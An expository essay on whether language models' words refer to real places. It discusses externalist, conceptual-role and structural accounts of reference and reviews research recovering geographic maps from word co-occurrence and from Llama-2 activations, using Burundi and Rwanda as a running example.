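Saul Kripke explained such cases by saying that someone names a thing and other people pick up the name from them, so later uses refer to the thing through a chain of speakers. Putnam added that people defer to experts, so someone who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false if he calls an elm a beech. On this view, known as externalism, what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

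Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models. People wrote the sentences in a training corpus, and their uses of "Peano" go back to Peano. A model trained on those sentences may inherit the reference even if it can't detect the history. The corpus differs in this way from a trail that ants happened to leave in the sand in the shape of Luke's sentence, which wouldn't mean anything. They compare such a model with Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth with only a text screen for contact. If Izzy learned to send sensible messages, most people would accept that he could refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled whether a model can refer, which they think depends on whether it belongs to the community of speakers that passes the name on.

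Ostertag replies in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025) that Kripke required more than a chain. Kripke wrote that the person receiving a name must also "intend when he learns it to use it with the same reference", because someone could hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to a pet aardvark. The name's history would still go back to the emperor, but the speaker would be talking about the aardvark. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that Putnam had a similar requirement, and that it's controversial whether language models can have such intentions.

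Ostertag also argues that history alone can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, since whenever people used the word in contact with water, they were in contact with oxygen too. Deferring to chemists would still take some understanding, because chemists use "water" more or less strictly depending on the job, and speakers would have to defer to the right uses. The same difficulty arises for Burundi, since the people who first used the name for the country were also in contact with its hills and its king.

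Of the two objections, the one about intentions seems more damaging to the case for models. The other, about how a name picks out water rather than oxygen, or the country rather than its hills, concerns the start of the chain, and people started it. A model comes in only at the end, where the question is whether it continues the existing use or merely produces the same letters. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be elaborate, since small children use names successfully without thinking about reference. They leave open whether a model can have even an implicit intention of this kind. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle would prevent models from referring if they had the intention, or if reference turned out not to need one.

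Baggio and Murphy object that causal histories explain reference only for names and words for natural kinds, and that words like "democracy" and "here" have nothing comparable. This doesn't affect "Burundi", which is a name. Their deeper objection is that only people refer, not words. On their view, Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader the same data, and the difference comes from the reader's thoughts. But that makes it hard to explain how a reader can misunderstand Luke by taking him to mean Gödel.

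Some philosophers think a model's words can refer even if the model doesn't belong to any community. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) holds that even n-gram models, which choose each word from counts of what followed the previous few, produce meaningful text. If that's right, a table of sentence openings can produce a "Burundi" that refers to Burundi. Reference would then be very weak evidence of knowledge, since such a simple system could achieve it. Luke's case also suggests this, because he refers to Peano but knows almost nothing about him.

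Causal history clearly separates "Burundi" from "Velmora", because the first name traces back to a country and the second only to a novelist who made it up. The two names may still work in the same way inside the network.

The case of Alice and the altered corpus is less clear. Wherever "Rwanda" appears in that corpus, the original author wrote "Burundi" and meant Burundi. The model's answer to Alice is true and about Burundi if the history of the training text determines what the word refers to, but false and about Rwanda if the community in which she asked her question does. Mandelkern and Linzen mention that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could leave its reference indeterminate, and this looks like such a case.

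### Roles among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, take Bender and Koller to assume, mistakenly in their view, that reference determines meaning, though Bender and Koller's own definition is about speakers' intentions. People can work out that a King of San Francisco would probably live in the Presidio, though there is no such king. Piantadosi and Hill argue that reference doesn't fix the concept even for ordinary objects. We can imagine postage stamps that are made of clear glass, too small to see, or bigger than a house for very large parcels, and nobody considered all of these when learning the word. Roughly, something is a stamp because you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. When credit cards appeared, everyone could see at once that they could be used to buy stamps, because "stamp"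 is connected with "pay".

On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that we can't determine from a model's architecture or training data whether it has meanings, and should look at how its internal states relate to one another. They think text is a good source of such relations because human concepts produced it. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity caused them.

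However, two words can have the same role but different referents. In Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, another planet is just like Earth except that its rivers and taps contain a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same conclusions from "this is water", but those on Earth were talking about H₂O and those on Twin Earth about XYZ. Coelho Mollo and Millière generalize this objection. They argue that indefinitely many networks of concepts are consistent, so something outside a network has to explain why it suits our world.

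Piantadosi and Hill can accept much of this. They treat reference as one part of a word's role, important for some concepts and irrelevant for others. They also agree that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, and so lacks part of the concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that the meaning of logical words such as "and" may consist entirely of relations to other words. But "Burundi" is about as clear an example as there is of a word for which reference matters. If a model had everything about the word except a connection with the country, it would be natural to say that it had learned a lot about how people talk but no geography.

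The view easily explains how "Velmora" can mean something even though the country is invented. But "Burundi" might have the same kind of role, so we can't tell from the role which of the two is a real place. If some of the texts mentioned that Velmora came from a novel, the roles would differ, but the difference would come only from other words.

When the names are exchanged, conceptual role implies that "Rwanda" refers to Burundi, because "Rwanda" has taken over the connections that "Burundi" had. The altered corpus puts "Rwanda" on the shore of Lake Tanganyika and gives it Bujumbura as its largest city. Alice has therefore received a true answer about Burundi, though it calls the country "Rwanda". This works only because "Lake Tanganyika" and "Bujumbura" already refer to the right places. If someone changed every name in the corpus, the pattern of roles would survive, but nothing in it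 would connect the names to places in Africa.

A few fixed points may be enough, though. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models the names of some colours and the numbers that screens use to display them, then asked for the numbers of other colours. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, did well, which suggests that it had already learned how colours relate to one another and needed only some examples to match those relations to the numbers. The coordinates of a handful of cities might likewise be enough to match what a model has learned about places to a map, but someone who already knows where the cities are would still have to supply those coordinates.

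### Structure that does some work

Internal structure might contribute to reference in a different way, if a system uses it to get something right. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, agrees that a match between internal states and the world proves nothing by itself. He starts from the place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots are strongly connected, and in several models of route planning the brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal. In these models, the match between the connections and the layout of the spots helps explain how the rat finds its way.

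For this to happen, later processing has to respond to the internal relations. If the colours of a person's neurons happened to match some pattern in the street outside, the colours wouldn't represent the street, because nothing in the brain responds to them. Success also has to depend on how well the relations match what they are supposed to represent. Distances between states in a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids, but that match wouldn't help the frog catch flies.

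We therefore need to know what counts as success for a language model, and Williams looks for the answer in its history. Frogs snap at small black things in the air. They have kept this habit because the things were usually flies, so a frog that swallows a pellet has failed even though the pellet was small and black. Training kept a bare model's weights because they gave high probabilities to the words that came next in the corpus. True continuations are often likely, but training favoured likely continuations even when they were false. Williams concludes that we should judge such a model by how well it predicts the text.

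He imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A bare model that still completes a sentence about Poland's capital with "Warsaw" is wrong about Poland, but it succeeds at its task of predicting text, because people still write "Warsaw". Burundi really did move its capital, from Bujumbura to Gitega. Where most texts still name Bujumbura, a model that completes the sentence that way is also wrong about the country but right about the text.

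Williams allows that a bare model might still represent real geography as a step towards predicting words. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, for example, it could start from the correct capital and then give a different city. Or it might rely directly on which names appear together in text. To find out, he proposes changing the activations to match either the real relations or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves the predictions. The test needs cases where the two differ, such as Australia, which texts may well mention more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. He adds that Chen and colleagues, who shifted a model's internal coordinates for cities, scored its answers against true geography and didn't try a rival structure based on word statistics.

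Velmora is a problem for this account. The model could build an internal map of Velmora, much as researchers have recovered a map of Middle-earth from Tolkien's text, and the map would improve its predictions just as a map of Burundi does. So a map can be useful even if it represents no real place. A defender can answer that Burundi's actual layout explains the patterns in texts about it, and hence why the map is useful, whereas for Velmora the explanation goes back only to the novelists' notes. That seems right, but this answer again depends on the causal chain that Mandelkern and Linzen rely on.

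Coelho Mollo and Millière combine the two ideas. In their view, a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and was selected by evolution, learning or training for doing so. The information can be indirect. Most people know of enriched uranium only through others but can still talk about it, and a model likewise gets its information from text that people wrote. The selection is harder to find in a model trained only to predict text, so they rely mainly on later training, in which raters prefer accurate answers. Williams agrees that this later training changes what counts as success. In a later post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière add more tentatively that predicting text may be enough in restricted domains such as board games. They also warn that a model's states may not match human concepts. For example, a state that helped to predict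 texts about both Burundi and eastern Congo might not stand for either.

One can turn Williams's argument about bare models against the raters. He says that training on text rewards likely words, which merely tend to be true. But raters reward answers they believe, which also merely tend to be true. If they all think that Bujumbura is still the capital, they will reward "Bujumbura". Raters do, however, read an answer as a claim about Burundi and can look it up, while the penalty in training on text only compares tokens. How much this helps depends on whether they actually check. They may also never see a question about Burundi, in which case the model's internal state would get its function from ratings of answers about other places.

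The bare model trained on the exchanged names makes no mistake by Williams's standard when it tells Alice "Tanzania", because its corpus continues that way. Its internal state for "Rwanda" would lie where Burundi belongs on the map. If ordinary raters then started to correct the model, they would mark the answer as false, because they use "Rwanda" for Rwanda, and training would move the model towards "Burundi". From then on, "Tanzania" would count as a mistake about Rwanda, even if the model still gave that answer on its next attempt and its weights had hardly changed.

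## How a map can arise from which words occur together

A model can learn where Burundi is from sentences such as "Burundi lies south of Rwanda". Most texts about Burundi don't give its position, but they contain a clue to it, because they mention Rwanda much more often than Mongolia. Lorries, refugees and diseases move more easily between neighbouring countries than between distant ones, and people write about these movements. The geographer Waldo Tobler stated the general idea as a law in 1970: everything is related to everything else, but nearby things are related more closely.

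If places' names occur together because the places are close, it should be possible to reconstruct the map from the text. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tried this with 50 large American cities and samples of three to five million words from each of three newspapers. In samples of this size, even neighbours such as Memphis and Nashville may never share a paragraph, so they compared the contexts in which the names appeared. They counted how often each word occurred in each paragraph, compressed the counts to 300 numbers per word, and measured how similar each city's numbers were to every other city's. A program then arranged the cities on a flat surface so that those with similar numbers lay close together.

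The correlation between this arrangement and the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. Even the best arrangement therefore accounts for only about 28 per cent (0.53 squared) of the variation in the cities' positions. Louwerse and Zwaan also asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the cities on a sheet blank except for two axes. The students' longitudes correlated with the true ones at 0.81 and their latitudes at 0.83. The best figures from any newspaper were 0.61 for longitude and 0.44 for latitude.

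American news stories often begin with a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville might have looked similar only because "Tennessee" followed both. To check this, Louwerse and Zwaan counted only how often two of the city names occurred within five words of each other in a trillion words of web text. The correlation was 0.32, so the newspaper format can't be the whole explanation.

Recchia and Louwerse (2014), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, raised the average correlation for the same newspapers to 0.66, mainly by leaving out very short documents. That figure is somewhat inflated because they chose the length cut-off that worked best on the same 50 cities.

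*Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (Louwerse and Benesh, 2012) did the same for Middle-earth. How often the names of cities occur together in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* predicts the cities' longitude and latitude on Tolkien's map. People who had read the books placed the cities in much the same positions as people who had memorised the map.

As with the invented Velmora, a map can arise from text about a place that doesn't exist, as long as authors keep the layout consistent. Tolkien did this with the help of his own maps, and journalists do it because they write about real roads. Tolkien's readers, like a language model, got their map from words alone, so it seems possible to learn a layout that way.

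### From counts to similarities

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation of why such maps appear. They prove their results for static word embeddings, which depend only on co-occurrence, and then check whether language models show the same patterns.

They start with the co-occurrence probability P(i, j), the fraction of all pairs of nearby words that consist of word i and word j. Their experiments use English Wikipedia, which has about 2.7 billion words. Two words count as nearby if they are within 16 words of each other, and closer pairs get more weight.

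Raw co-occurrence is a poor guide to how closely two words are connected. As Recchia and Louwerse point out, "horse" occurs with "the" more often than with "saddle", simply because "the" is everywhere. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the probability of the pair with what it would be if the two words were scattered independently:

PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))].

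If "Rwanda" and "Burundi" occur together five times as often as chance would predict, their PMI is ln 5 ≈ 1.61. Unconnected words have a PMI of zero. For two words that never occur together it is minus infinity, which is awkward to calculate with, so Karkada and colleagues use a substitute. If r is the ratio inside the brackets, the substitute is

M(i, j) = 2(r − 1)/(r + 1),

which always lies between −2 and 2. For a ratio of 1.5 it gives 0.400, where PMI gives 0.405. For a ratio of 5 it gives 1.33, so the two drift apart for strongly connected words.

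The central assumption is that when i and j are place names, M(i, j) depends only on the distance between the two places. It should then be the same for two towns 100 kilometres apart in Uganda as for two towns 100 kilometres apart in Peru. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving a pair of places around the map without changing the distance between them leaves M(i, j) unchanged.

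The assumption can't be exactly true. Belgium administered Rwanda and Burundi until 1962, so texts mention Belgium with them far more often than its distance would suggest. Karkada and colleagues found a similar distortion in their data on historical years, where the many articles about the two world wars put kinks in an otherwise smooth curve. They measured co-occurrence between months and between years, and in both cases it fell roughly exponentially with separation, as their formulas require. For places, they tested only the consequences of the assumption and didn't measure how co-occurrence changes with distance.

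### Three countries in a line

An embedding method turns a table of similarities into coordinates. It gives each word a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying two words' lists entry by entry and adding the products gives roughly their similarity in the table. The lists that fit best come from the table's leading eigenvectors, which an example with three countries can illustrate.

Uganda, Rwanda and Burundi lie roughly in a line from north to south. Suppose each has a similarity of 1 with itself, neighbours have a similarity of 0.5, and the two ends have a similarity of 0.25. We centre the table by subtracting the average of each row and each column and adding back the overall average, which removes whatever all three countries have in common:

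| | Uganda | Rwanda | Burundi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | 0.444 | −0.139 | −0.306 |
| Rwanda | −0.139 | 0.278 | −0.139 |
| Burundi | −0.306 | −0.139 | 0.444 |

If we give Uganda the number 1, Rwanda 0 and Burundi −1, and multiply the table by these numbers, Uganda's new number is 0.444 × 1 − 0.139 × 0 − 0.306 × (−1) = 0.75. Rwanda's is 0 and Burundi's is −0.75. Each new number is 0.75 times the old one, so (1, 0, −1) is an eigenvector of the table and 0.75 is its eigenvalue. Another eigenvector is (1, −2, 1), with an eigenvalue of about 0.42.

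An embedding with only one number per country keeps the pattern with the larger eigenvalue, because that pattern reproduces more of the table. Scaled to length one, the pattern is (1, 0, −1)/√2. Multiplying it by the square root of the eigenvalue gives Uganda 0.61, Rwanda 0 and Burundi −0.61. These numbers put the countries in the right order from north to south, although the table contained no latitudes.

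A linear probe could turn these numbers into degrees. The best fit to the latitudes of Kampala, Kigali and Bujumbura is

latitude ≈ 3.02 × coordinate − 1.67,

which gives 0.2, −1.7 and −3.5. The true values are about 0.3, −1.9 and −3.4. Three points are far too few to test a formula with two fitted numbers, but researchers follow the same procedure with thousands of places.

### Why latitude is easy to read out

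Multiplying by the table scales the pattern (1, 0, −1) by a larger factor than (1, −2, 1) because (1, 0, −1) changes more gradually along the line. The multiplication replaces each place's number with a weighted sum in which nearby places count most. Neighbouring numbers reinforce one another when they are similar and partly cancel when they jump up and down from one place to the next.

The same holds for a long row of places. The strongest pattern rises slowly from one end to the other, the next one goes up and comes down again, and the later ones are faster and faster waves. When similarity fades exponentially with distance, Karkada and colleagues show that the strength of a wave is proportional to

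2σ / (1 + σ²k²),

where k is the wave's frequency and σ is the distance over which similarity fades. For fast waves, doubling the frequency cuts the strength to about a quarter. An embedding of limited size therefore keeps the slow waves and drops the fast ones.

Latitude also changes slowly across a map, so a weighted sum of a few slow waves can approximate it, and a linear probe computes exactly this kind of sum. Karkada and colleagues prove that on a regular grid the squared error shrinks at least about as fast as r^(−1/D), where r is the number of waves and D is the number of dimensions. Halving this upper bound on the error takes twice as many waves on a timeline (D = 1) and four times as many on a map (D = 2).

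Real places don't lie on a grid, so Karkada and colleagues calculated the patterns numerically for the 48 contiguous US states. They invented a table in which the similarity between two states depended only on the distance between their centres, and computed its leading eigenvectors. They compared these with the main patterns in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, in a Google model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from 2024. In all three, the strongest patterns varied gradually across the country, much like the table's eigenvectors.

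This is encouraging, although Karkada and colleagues judged the match by looking at coloured maps and didn't report how close it was. They also left out the strongest pattern in Gemma because it was unrelated to geography. It separated states whose names take two tokens, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest. Gemma's activations for "May" fit in with those for the other months only when the prompt made clear that the word meant a month, and the theory doesn't explain this adjustment to context. But it does show that co-occurrence alone can produce a map, which matters for interpreting the maps that researchers have found in Llama-2.

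### The circle of months

The months of the year form a circle, since December is as close to January as June is to July. In Wikipedia, months that are closer in the year occur together more often, so the theory predicts that their embeddings will also form a circle, and they do.

Karkada and colleagues then erased the evidence that seemed to produce the circle. In the table for 25,000 words, they replaced all the values between one month and another with zero, as if the months had nothing to do with each other. Embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word still arranged the months in a circle and in the right order. (They left "May" out of this analysis because it is also a verb.)

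The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". January and February therefore have similar connections to thousands of words, even when the table contains no connection between the two. An embedding with 25,000 numbers per word could reproduce the zeros in the erased block exactly, but one with 1,000 has to compress the table, and it keeps the broad seasonal pattern that runs through much of the vocabulary. The eigenvalue of that pattern grows with the number of seasonal words, so the erased block, which stays at 12 × 12 entries, matters less.

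When Karkada and colleagues shrank the table to the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words, with the same block erased, the months still came out in order. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months no longer came out in order.

This account also gives a reason for the assumption about distance. Suppose each passage belongs to some time of year, and each word is more likely near its own season. When we average over the year, the PMI of two words depends only on how far apart their seasons are. Karkada and colleagues say that a similar argument works for geography, with the place a passage is about as the hidden variable. If so, "Rwanda" and "Burundi" could end up close together even if no text named both, because both occur with "Tutsi", "Bukavu" and "Great Lakes".

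They ran the erasing experiment only on months, however. They also changed only the entries in the table and didn't remove any sentences from Wikipedia, so a sentence about skiing in December and January still counted towards the link between "ski" and each month. By contrast, *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, a study by psychologists at Indiana University, controlled experimentally which words occurred together and found that direct co-occurrence was necessary. The two results may be compatible, since the indirect route needs a large vocabulary of words that share the hidden variable, and a small or artificial corpus may not have such a vocabulary.

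### A rougher map of Africa

American states and cities are favourable cases because so many people write about them. *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models* (Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues, 2025) compared the distances between the 50 most populous cities on each continent with the differences between their embeddings, in ten models from 2024 or earlier. For Africa, a straight-line fit between the two accounted for 1% to 17% of the variation (an R² of 0.01 to 0.17), depending on the model. The highest R² for any continent was 0.38, for Asia in an OpenAI embedding model. African cities tended to be closer in the embeddings to Western cities than to their own neighbours.

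Decoupes and colleagues suggest that cities in regions with little coverage rarely occur together in the training text and occur more often with foreign cities. A report from Bujumbura might mention Brussels or New York, where diplomats meet, but not Kigali. This would fit the theory, because the distance assumption fails when authors write about a region mainly in connection with somewhere else. But they couldn't inspect the models' corpora to check. Their method may also have contributed. When a name wasn't in a model's vocabulary, they averaged the embeddings of its pieces. In BERT, a Google model from 2018, they did this for 95 per cent of large African cities and 77 per cent of European ones.

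A model with a low R² can still have information about location. The comparison used each embedding as a whole, which also reflects a city's size, language, climate and history, whereas a linear probe can pick out the directions related to latitude. Llama 2 had an R² of 0.06 for Africa but named the right country for 83 per cent of African capitals. Embeddings can also reflect distances fairly well in a model that can't name a capital's country. GeoLM, a model trained further on sentences generated from a street map, had the highest R² for Europe, at 0.37, but didn't name the right country for any capital in the world. Some of its answers, such as "archived" and "Metacritic", weren't countries.

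### Distance and direction

In the example with three countries, we can reverse every sign, so that Uganda gets −0.61 and Burundi 0.61. The reversed coordinates fit the table just as well, because the similarities come from multiplying coordinates and two minus signs cancel. We can therefore tell from the coordinates that Rwanda is in the middle, but not which end is south.

Louwerse and Zwaan admitted that their method would have produced the same result if north and south, or east and west, had been swapped. Gatti and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, add that such data don't even separate latitude from longitude. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, this limit applies generally because rotating or reflecting a map leaves every distance the same.

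A probe can make this problem easy to miss because researchers show it which direction is north when they fit its weights to the true latitudes of some of the places. If the embedding had come out with the opposite signs, the weight in the formula above would have been −3.02 instead of 3.02, and the predictions would have been identical. Recchia and Louwerse supplied the directions explicitly by giving their program the coordinates of 1,283 American towns. To locate a city, the program found the towns with the highest PMI with that city's name, discarded any that were too far from the rest, and averaged the positions of the others. The correlation with the real map rose to between 0.78 and 0.91.

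Karkada and colleagues don't discuss how a model might learn which way is south, but an inference from their theory is that co-occurrence would be of little help. "Burundi is south of Rwanda" and "Rwanda is south of Burundi" contain the same words. In both sentences, each country's name stands two words away from "south", and the count treats words to the left and to the right alike. The two sentences therefore add exactly the same amount to the link between "south" and each country, although one is true and the other false. (Because closer pairs count for more, the links with "is" and "of" differ slightly, but those words occur with almost everything.)

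A large corpus may contain other hints. Places in the far south occur with "Antarctica", which also occurs with "south", and this could help a model associate one end of the map with "south". Such hints would help more with Chile and Canada than with Burundi and Rwanda, which are both small and just south of the equator.

A transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, takes in the order of words, and training on next-token prediction rewards using that order. In the three-country table, Uganda and Burundi have the same similarity with Rwanda, so distances alone give no basis for predicting one over the other after "The country to the south of Rwanda is". If a model gave each a probability of 0.5 and the next word was "Burundi", its penalty would be −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. A model that gave "Burundi" a probability of 0.86 would have a penalty of about 0.15.

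A model could reach the lower penalty either by storing the order of each pair of neighbours separately or by learning the orientation of its map once.

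## What it shows that locations can be read out of a model

If a language model has learned a map with an orientation, researchers should be able to find it in the activations. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract "an actual map of the world" from Llama-2. Much of the current dispute began with that paper.

They took the names of 39,585 places, including cities, lakes and buildings, from a database built on Wikipedia, leaving out places whose articles had fewer than 5,000 views in three years. They ran each name through three sizes of Llama-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, fitted linear probes for latitude and longitude, and tested the probes on places they had not used for fitting. Accuracy rose through the first half of the network's layers and then levelled off. It made little difference whether they asked the model for the place's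 coordinates or gave it only the name. More flexible probes, which could fit curves, were hardly more accurate than the linear ones.

Gurnee and Tegmark measured accuracy mainly with R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average).

R² is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for a probe that gives every place the average latitude, and negative for a probe that does worse than that. For places around the world, R² was 0.88 for the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.91 for the largest. It was 0.80 to 0.86 for places in the United States, but only 0.22 to 0.36 for places in New York City.

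R² depends heavily on how far apart the places are. Suppose a probe's latitude estimate is 5 degrees off for every place on a worldwide list, and the latitudes typically differ from their average by 25 degrees. R² is then 1 − 5²/25² = 0.96. For Kampala, Kigali and Bujumbura, which lie within 4 degrees of latitude of each other, the same 5-degree error gives an R² of about −10.

The worldwide R² can therefore be high even when errors are larger than a small country. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the experiment with the 7-billion-weight model. On a somewhat easier subset of the places, half the predictions were more than 758 kilometres from the true location. The centres of Rwanda and Burundi are about 160 kilometres apart. The predictions could still place Burundi south of Rwanda if both were off in the same direction, but R² doesn't measure whether the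 two countries are in the right order.

### A map or a list of countries

A probe could also get a high score if the model had no map at all. Suppose the model has a separate feature for each country, which is 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. A probe could then compute

latitude ≈ 1.3 × (in Uganda) − 1.9 × (in Rwanda) − 3.4 × (in Burundi) + …,

with a term for every country. It would put each place at the centre of its country, but the model itself would contain only a list of which places belong to which country. The latitudes would come from the researchers, who supplied them when they fitted the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this possibility themselves.

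Barenholtz calculated how well a probe would do if it gave every place the average coordinates of its country. R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than for any of the Llama-2 models. Nearly all the variation in the coordinates is between countries, so a high R² doesn't show whether a model has a map of the places or only a list of which country each one is in.

To separate the two, Gurnee and Tegmark refitted the probe with one country left out at a time. If the model had only an unconnected feature for each country, the probe would have no weight for the missing country's feature, and its predictions for places there should be no better than chance. They scored the predictions by proximity error, which for Bujumbura is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to the real Bujumbura than Bujumbura's own predicted position is. Chance gives 0.5. For the largest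 model, the average error was 0.071 when the fitting data included other places in the same country and 0.164 when it left them out.

The probe placed the missing countries in roughly the right position relative to the others, but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has learned the layout and the probe has learned only how to convert it into degrees. They acknowledge that features for larger or overlapping regions could produce the same result. If a model had features for East Africa, for former Belgian territories and for coffee-growing countries, a probe could put Burundi near Rwanda without any data from Burundi. But those three features wouldn't determine which of the two is further south. A more direct test would leave out both countries and check whether the probe places Burundi south of Rwanda.

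A list of countries also contains nothing about where places lie inside each country. To test for this information, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predicted and true coordinates and correlated the remainders. For the 7-billion-weight Llama-2, the correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When he removed this within-country detail by replacing each prediction with the average prediction for its country, the overall R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

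But these correlations understate what the activations contain. A probe for the whole world reduces its error mostly by getting the country right, and the directions that are best for this may lose detail within countries. Barenholtz also removed from the activations everything that a linear formula could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to the remainder. R² fell to almost zero, as expected, but the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. So Llama-2 has information about location that a list of countries lacks. Places in large countries dominate this measure because they are further apart, so the result may depend much more on places in Texas and Siberia than on places in Burundi.

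The extra information could still consist of labels for smaller areas. In one layer of the same model, *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) found many features concentrated on single US states, after a rotation that made each feature respond to fewer places. The choice of rotation matters because the slow waves in Karkada and colleagues' theory can be added together so that they peak at one place and nearly cancel elsewhere. The same activations can therefore look like gradual coordinates or like local labels.

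Gurnee and Tegmark's guess combines the two, with the model representing each place as a mixture of nearby reference points at several scales. Bujumbura might activate a feature for Burundi strongly and features for Rwanda and eastern Congo slightly. The overlaps between features would then encode how places are laid out, which a plain list of countries doesn't.

When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every method he tried did worse than guessing the average. R² for Llama-2 was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. With Africa left out, half of the predictions for African places were off by more than 19 degrees of latitude, about the distance from Khartoum to Bujumbura. If a single direction in the activations tracked latitude evenly across the globe, and the probe had found it, leaving out Africa should have done little harm. The failure makes the published world map look less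 like something already in the model and more like something the probe pieced together region by region. It doesn't rule out a map in the model, because a formula fitted to a curved layout can work well between known places and badly beyond them.

### Cities in the Atlantic

Marcus complained that the map put dozens of cities in the Atlantic Ocean, thousands of miles off the East Coast. He wrote that no sensible person would think there were cities there, and that a correlation between where cities are and what people say about them is "no substitute for a map".

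The fitting method may partly explain the misplaced cities. Least squares penalises large errors so heavily that it favours compromises. If the activations for a place called London fit England and Ontario equally well, the prediction with the lowest expected penalty is halfway between them, in the Atlantic, even if nothing in the model corresponds to a city there. The misplaced cities are therefore poor evidence that the model is wrong about those cities, and they are also a reason not to treat the printed map as the model's own.

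The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who has written a book with Marcus, suggested a test of whether the model uses these positions. The test asks the model for the distance between a city that the probe puts in the ocean and one that it puts in the right place. If the probe puts Scranton, Pennsylvania, at 40 degrees west instead of 76, a model that relied on that position would answer that Scranton is about 3,300 kilometres from Norwich in England, when the real distance is about 5,700. Davis offered "very long odds" against models using the positions in this way.

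Gurnee and Tegmark didn't run this test. It would need pairs of cities whose distance apart nobody has written down, since a model could otherwise repeat a figure from its training text. A correct answer would show that the model hadn't relied on the misplaced position, but not whether it had used a better map that the probe missed. In response to the same kind of criticism, *More than Correlation* reports that changing spatial activations inside two other models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, affected their predictions.

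Davis also noticed that the probe treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees, although the two ends are the same meridian. Two Fijian islands on either side of it can be 200 kilometres apart and differ by 358 degrees on this scale. However, Gurnee and Tegmark chose the scale, and they could have fitted probes to the sine and cosine of longitude instead, which don't jump at the meridian. The objection therefore applies to the probe and doesn't settle whether the model's own layout wraps round.

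There is some tentative evidence that such layouts can. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, studied a Google model that turns a text into one list of numbers. They chose a few places at either end of a route, subtracted one end's numbers from the other's, and ranked the places in between along the resulting direction, without fitting a probe. One route went from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan, so it crossed the point where longitude jumps from 180 to −180. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect order and around 0 for a random one. On this route it was 0.85. If the direction had only separated Asian places from an equal number of American ones, τ would have been about 0.5.

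Feuerstein and colleagues say only that the model may be capturing a circle, and they gave it the country along with each city's name. In another of their tests, the Statue of Liberty came out far from New York. They suspect its many replicas or the ordinary words in its name were responsible.

Marcus was also criticizing a stronger claim than the paper now makes. He quoted a line about "literal world models" that isn't in the current abstract, which claims only that language models have "basic ingredients of a world model". Gurnee and Tegmark say that these representations aren't a causal world model in themselves, and they "conjecture, but do not show" that the map belongs to a fuller causal model. They also warn that a successful probe doesn't imply that the model uses what the probe finds, although they take some experiments on single neurons as evidence that it does.

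Marcus has a more demanding standard. He thinks something counts as a model only if the system can use it for other purposes, such as navigation, or to answer reliably whether Newark is off the coast of the United States. A map that a probe can recover might be part of such a model but still fall well short of being one.

### What simpler methods recover

Marcus also complained that the finding wasn't new. He pointed to Louwerse and Zwaan's 2009 work and to a 2017 comparison of several older techniques, and doubted whether language models did any better.

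An earlier comparison gave him some support. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) fitted probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. They compared Word2Vec, a set of static word embeddings, with GPT-2 and two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa. The average errors were 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres. A linear probe's error was lower with the real coordinates than with shuffled ones, by 50 per cent for Word2Vec, 56 per cent for the larger BERT and 36 per cent for GPT-2. With a more flexible probe, Word2Vec did best.

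Gurnee and Tegmark replied that these models were too small. The largest had about 345 million weights, some 200 times fewer than the largest Llama-2. Liétard and colleagues had found that larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than smaller ones. But Gurnee and Tegmark didn't try static embeddings on their list of places, so readers couldn't tell how much of the high score was due to the language model.

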